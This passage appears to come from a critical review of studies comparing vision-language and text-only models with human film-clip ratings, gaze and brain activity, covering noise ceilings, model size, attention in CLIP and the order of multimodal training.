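Even 52% is probably too high, because the ceiling of 0.58 is the correlation between one person's noisy ratings and the group's average. The researchers instead correlated each model's scores with the average rating for each clip, and an average over 200 people contains much less noise. If the participants' errors are independent, a perfect model could correlate with that average at over 0.99. FLAVA's 0.42 would then account for only about 18% of the variance in the average ratings. A typical participant also predicts the group's average rating better than FLAVA does (0.58 compared with 0.42).

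A stricter analysis kept each person's ratings separate and tested predictions on clips left out of the fitting. With images, FLAVA explained 7.6% of the variance and GPT-4 explained 6.1%. Every text-only model did worse than guessing the average rating. The benefit of images therefore doesn't depend on how the researchers set the ceiling, but the models match human ratings much less closely than one would expect from the 72% figure.

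### Does the study rule out size?

Kewenig and colleagues conclude that parameter count had no effect, mainly because FLAVA did as well as GPT-4 and much better than LLaMA. They report that FLAVA has 1.3 billion parameters, but it may be even smaller than that. The model card for *flava full* on Hugging Face lists standard "base"-size image and text encoders, plus six layers that combine their output, which suggests a total of a few hundred million parameters.

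Comparing FLAVA, LLaMA and GPT-4 can't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in task, architecture and training data. FLAVA fills in a missing word, LLaMA predicts the next word, and GPT-4 answered a question about relevance. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, so nobody can plot its score against parameter count. One caption places GPT-4 and LLaMA in the same model family, but OpenAI built GPT-4 and Meta built LLaMA.

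The scoring method may also have helped FLAVA. The paper describes FLAVA's score both as the probability of a missing word and as the similarity between the word and the scene. Similarity, unlike LLaMA's next-word probability, is close to what the participants judged.

FLAVA's raw correlation of 0.42 is not reliably higher than GPT-4's 0.40, because with 100 clips each has a margin of error of about ±0.16. GPT-4 did best on subtitles alone. If it is the largest of the three models, its size may be the reason, but it was also the only model given the participants' instructions, which could equally explain the result.

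A fairer test would attach the same adapter to LLaMA models of several sizes, train it the same way each time, and compare their scores with and without images. If the 65B model with subtitles alone still did worse than the 7B model with images, that would be good evidence that images matter more than parameters for this task.

### Attention in CLIP

Kewenig and colleagues tested the role of attention with six versions of CLIP. Three process images with a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and uses attention to combine them. The other three use a ResNet, an older type of network that processes an image by combining information from small neighbouring areas. CLIP doesn't predict words, so the researchers used its scores for how well each candidate word matched the frames and dialogue.

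Across several subsets of clips, the ViT versions' correlation with people's ratings averaged 0.217, compared with 0.150 for the ResNet versions. On the clips with the most predictable target words, the best ViT reached 0.396 and the best ResNet 0.238. When the versions were paired by size, the overall difference was significant only for the middle pair (p = 0.003), not for the largest (p = 0.055) or the smallest (p = 0.11). The smallest pair did show a ViT advantage when the target word was highly predictable.

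Both kinds of CLIP model use attention, so this comparison is between more attention and less. According to the code on Hugging Face, CLIP's ResNet uses attention in its final pooling layer, which condenses the image into one vector. All versions of CLIP also process text with a transformer. The ResNet and the ViT differ in other ways too, so attention may not be the reason for the ViT's advantage.

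The CLIP results don't rule out an effect of model size either. In the most complete regression, size was one of the main predictors of the match with people, along with word predictability and its interaction with architecture. Size had no significant effect within either type of network, but three models of each type are too few to show that it doesn't matter. The size ranking is also doubtful, because ViT-16 and ViT-32, which the researchers treat as small and medium, are nearly the same size. The numbers in their names are image patch widths in pixels.

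To test attention more directly, the researchers disrupted it in one ViT, either by giving every patch equal weight or by shuffling the learned weights between patches. With normal attention, clips with higher CLIP scores also tended to get higher ratings from people, but either change reversed this relationship.

The result shows that CLIP depends on its learned attention weights, but not that those weights resemble human attention. Changing them in all 12 layers probably damages the model's image processing in general. In the earlier study by Cui and colleagues, removing 1% of a language model's weights similarly destroyed most of its fit to brain activity. A useful control would disrupt another part of CLIP until the model's ability to match images with captions fell by the same amount, then check whether its fit to people's ratings fell less.

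### Where people and models look

Kewenig and colleagues also compared attention weights with people's gaze. They divided each clip into 15 segments of 400 milliseconds and mapped where people looked in each. They correlated these maps with maps of model attention from CLIP and from BLIP, a captioning model. Both models have attention within the image. BLIP also has cross-attention, in which the text determines how much weight each part of the image gets.

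| Attention | Correlation with gaze | Human ceiling | Ratio | Ratio squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, cross-attention | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| CLIP, image attention | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| BLIP, image attention | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

The paper reports 70%, 52% and 45% for these three, which match the squared ratios. It reports unsquared ratios for the ratings, so the 72% for FLAVA and the 70% for BLIP are on different scales. The last row also uses different human data, from people who watched without sound.

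The overlap was greatest when the scene contained something related to the target word. In one example, the correlation was positive while the related thing was on screen and fell to −0.16 when it was not. BLIP's cross-attention also predicted gaze better than assuming that people tend to look at the centre of the screen. But the webcams were accurate only to about 100 to 150 pixels on a picture 1,280 pixels wide, so the maps show only roughly where in a scene people looked.

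*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026), a more controlled study, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about transformers. The study compared four captioning models trained on the same data. Each combined one of two image encoders (a ResNet-type convolutional network, or CNN, or a ViT) with one of two caption-writing decoders (an LSTM or a transformer). A laboratory eye-tracker recorded 49 people looking at 200 photographs. Some participants described the whole scene, and others described what a person in it was paying attention to. The table gives each model's correlation with human gaze as a percentage of the correlation between people, without squaring.

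| Image encoder and decoder | Describing attention | Describing the scene |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and LSTM | 89% | 89% |
| ViT and LSTM | 81% | 83% |
| CNN and transformer | 74% | 60% |
| ViT and transformer | 57% | 47% |

In the newer study, the LSTM decoders matched people's gaze better than the transformers did, and the CNN encoders did better than the ViTs. This conflicts less than it seems to with the results of Kewenig and colleagues, who compared CLIP's ViT and ResNet versions on ratings, not gaze. The LSTM decoders also use attention to choose parts of the image, but they calculate the attention weights differently from the transformers.

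The LSTM decoders' high scores should also be treated with some caution, because they are rank correlations, which ignore how large the differences between image patches are. An LSTM that gives 0.52% of its attention to a face and 0.51% to the sky can score as well as one that gives them 50% and 1%. The LSTMs spread their attention almost evenly over all 196 patches of an image, while people's gaze was concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. The transformers' attention was more concentrated than the LSTMs', though still much less so than people's, and it changed more between the two tasks.

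The CNN and LSTM model, with 63M parameters, predicted where people looked about as well as two large vision-language models with 7B and 9B, more than a hundred times as many. But the large models had not been trained on these tasks, so this is not a controlled test of size. When people described the scene, an older method that only measures how much each area stands out from the rest of the image did as well as the best of the trained models. Predicting where people look may therefore require little understanding of language.

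### Vision-language models reading plain text

In the film study, models with images had more information than those without. In *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning from images changes how a model processes text when no image is present. They compared three pairs of models, each consisting of a text-only model of about 7B parameters and a vision-language model made by training that text-only model further on images and text. The two models in a pair are nearly the same size, and both read the same sentences without images.

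Wu and colleagues worked with the same reading data as Gao and colleagues and also used attention weights to predict backward eye movements and the brain activity at those moments.

| Text-only and vision-language model | Looking back | Difference in fit to whole-brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 and Qwen2-VL | Better with vision (p = 0.007) | −0.0006 |
| DeepSeek and DeepSeek-VL | Better with vision (p = 0.002) | 0.0005 |
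| Mistral and Idefics2 | No significant difference (p = 0.17) | 0.0014 |

For the scans, Wu and colleagues found that the scores were equivalent, which is a stronger result than finding no significant difference. All three differences were reliably within 0.01, the margin they had set in advance for equivalence. In a smaller Qwen2 pair, with about 1.5B and 2B parameters, vision also improved the fit to backward eye movements but not to the scans as a whole.

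An average over all sentences could hide a benefit for sentences about visible things, so the researchers scored each sentence by how strongly its words evoke something seen, using people's ratings of individual words. In the Qwen2 and DeepSeek pairs, the vision-language model's advantage on the scans grew as sentences became more visual. The effect was modest, accounting for 2.0% and 2.8% of the variation between sentences, and was not significant in the smaller Qwen2 pair.

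These results are the closest available match to the size comparisons, since Gao and colleagues found that larger LLaMA models also predicted backward eye movements better. But the larger LLaMA models fitted the scans better, while adding vision made no overall difference. On this evidence, increasing model size improves the fit to brain activity during reading more than adding images does. The comparison is indirect because the two studies used different models and tested predictions on new text differently.

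The gains may come from additional training rather than from images. All the vision-language models had trained on an additional 225 billion to 1.4 trillion tokens of text and images. A text-only model trained further on the same text might have improved just as much.

### Single words and concepts

Studies of single words give more support to the idea that images help, though their results conflict. Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing*, compared ten models with fMRI scans of 16 people thinking about 180 words. Participants saw each word in six sentences and, separately, with six pictures.

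The researchers used representational similarity analysis, which compares distances instead of fitting a regression. For each of the 16,110 possible pairs of the 180 words, they calculated how different the brain responses were and how different the model's vectors were. The score is the correlation between these two sets of distances. If people's brains respond similarly to "dog" and "cat" but differently to "dog" and "law", a good model's vectors should show the same pattern. Because there are no weights to fit, wider vectors don't give a model the extra freedom that complicates the encoding studies.

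Vision-language models tended to match the scans better than text-only models, with both pictures and sentences. The advantage with sentences is more informative, because the text-only models could not use the pictures. However, further tests suggested that only some vision-language models, such as LXMERT and Idefics2, had learned more human-like concepts during training. Others depended heavily on the context they received during the test. The evidence is mixed even for Idefics2. Wu and colleagues point out that it had no significant advantage over Mistral, the text-only model it was built on, when both received only sentences.

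VisualBERT and LXMERT, two older, smaller models built around networks like BERT, matched the scans better than Idefics2 and LLaVA-NeXT, which contain language models with billions of parameters. Like FLAVA, the smaller models process images and words together throughout much of the network, while the larger ones receive images through an added component. The result is consistent with the idea that how a model combines images and words matters more than its size, but the models also differ in their training data and in what they learned to predict.

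Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge that two of them had earlier found the opposite. When participants saw isolated nouns and all models received only text, text-only models matched the scans better, even for concrete nouns. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that people may not think much about how a thing looks when they see only its name. The earlier study also compared text-only models with models like CLIP, which learn to match whole captions with images and may learn less about individual words. As Wu and colleagues summarize it, *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) found a match between language models and brain regions that respond to the same concept in words and pictures, but no advantage for models trained on images.

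Studies may disagree partly because images help mainly with words for visible things, which would make each result depend on the words tested. Bavaresco and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Pezzelle and others in which vision-language models matched people's similarity judgements better than text-only models did, but only for pairs of concrete words. Wu and colleagues also found a larger benefit for more visual sentences.

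### Films and speech

Models that combine several kinds of input often predict the brain activity of people watching films better than single-input models do. López-Cardona and colleagues review one study in which models trained on video and sound did better in language, visual and auditory areas. In another, combined models did better in areas for language and social understanding but not in visual areas.

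Most of these comparisons share a problem with the film-clip study. A person watching a film sees and hears it, so a model that receives both the sights and sounds has more of the information the brain is responding to. Its better fit doesn't necessarily mean it has learned to process either kind of input in a more human-like way.

*Multi-modal brain encoding models for multi-modal stimuli* (2025) compared ImageBind and TVLT, two models that combine different kinds of input, with models for video or speech alone. Training improved the fit to brain activity significantly, but the untrained versions still predicted it better than random vectors did. Some of the fit therefore comes from the structure of the network and its input, as it does in text models.

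*Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) controlled for more of the differences between models. The researchers recorded from electrodes inside the brains of people watching films and compared SimCLR, a model that learns from images alone, with SLIP, which has the same architecture, size and training set but also learns from captions. The comparison helped identify an average of 141 sites out of 1,090, about 13%, where the brain seems to combine vision and language.

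This is good evidence that adding a second kind of input can improve the fit without adding parameters. But it concerns adding language to a vision model, while the question here is about adding vision to a language model. The improvement also appeared at only a minority of sites.

Evidence on speech is harder to compare with evidence on size. Larger versions of the speech-recognition model Whisper fit brain activity better, but Whisper differs from a text model such as OPT in far more than its input. A matched test would train networks of equal size on recordings, on transcripts of the same recordings, and on both, then compare how well they predict brain scans of people listening to new stories. It would also be useful to scan people reading silently, because any advantage for the speech-trained model in that group could not come from access to the sound.

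### Learning images and text together

Kewenig and colleagues propose that learning images and text together from the start matters more than adding vision to a finished language model. They suggest that FLAVA did as well as GPT-4 because it learned to connect words with images from scratch, while the GPT models first learned from language alone.

OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* says that GPT-4 with vision had the same training process as GPT-4, and that the model first learned to predict the next word from a large dataset of text and images. According to lecture slides from Georgia Tech, FLAVA's developers first trained its text encoder on text and its image encoder on images, then trained the whole model on both. The supplement to *FLAVA* reports that starting from separately trained encoders significantly improved the model's results on all tasks. The difference between FLAVA and GPT-4 is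 therefore not that one learned from text and images together and the other added images later.

LLaMA is a better example of adding vision later, and it gained the least from images. But the researchers kept LLaMA's original weights fixed and trained only the adapter, so the language model itself could not learn from images. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this could be why it gained so little. Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL, made by retraining all the weights of a finished language model, both predicted backward eye movements better than their text-only parents. Idefics2, whose training made only limited changes to the original weights, showed no significant gain, and its internal vectors stayed closest to its parent's. Adding vision late may therefore help if training can change the whole language model. With only three pairs, though, other differences in training could also explain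 these results.

An experiment that isolated the order of training would start with several copies of one network and give them the same text, including the captions of a set of images, the same number of times. Only the use of the images would differ:

- The first copy reads the captions but never receives the images.
- The second trains on text and then on captions with their images.
- The third receives text and captioned images mixed together from the beginning.
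- The fourth receives the same mixture, but with each caption attached to the wrong image.

The difference between the second and third copies would measure the benefit of learning both together. The first copy would control for the extra text in the captions, and the fourth for any benefit from processing images unrelated to the words. Wu and colleagues say such controlled training is the step missing from their own work, and the four captioning models of Christian and colleagues show that it is feasible at a small scale.

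Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would allow a direct comparison between adding images and adding parameters. If the 100M model trained on captioned images from the start matched people's film-clip ratings better than a 10B model trained only on text, then images would help more than a hundredfold increase in size on that task. The ranking might reverse on brain scans of people reading, where adding vision has so far made no overall difference.
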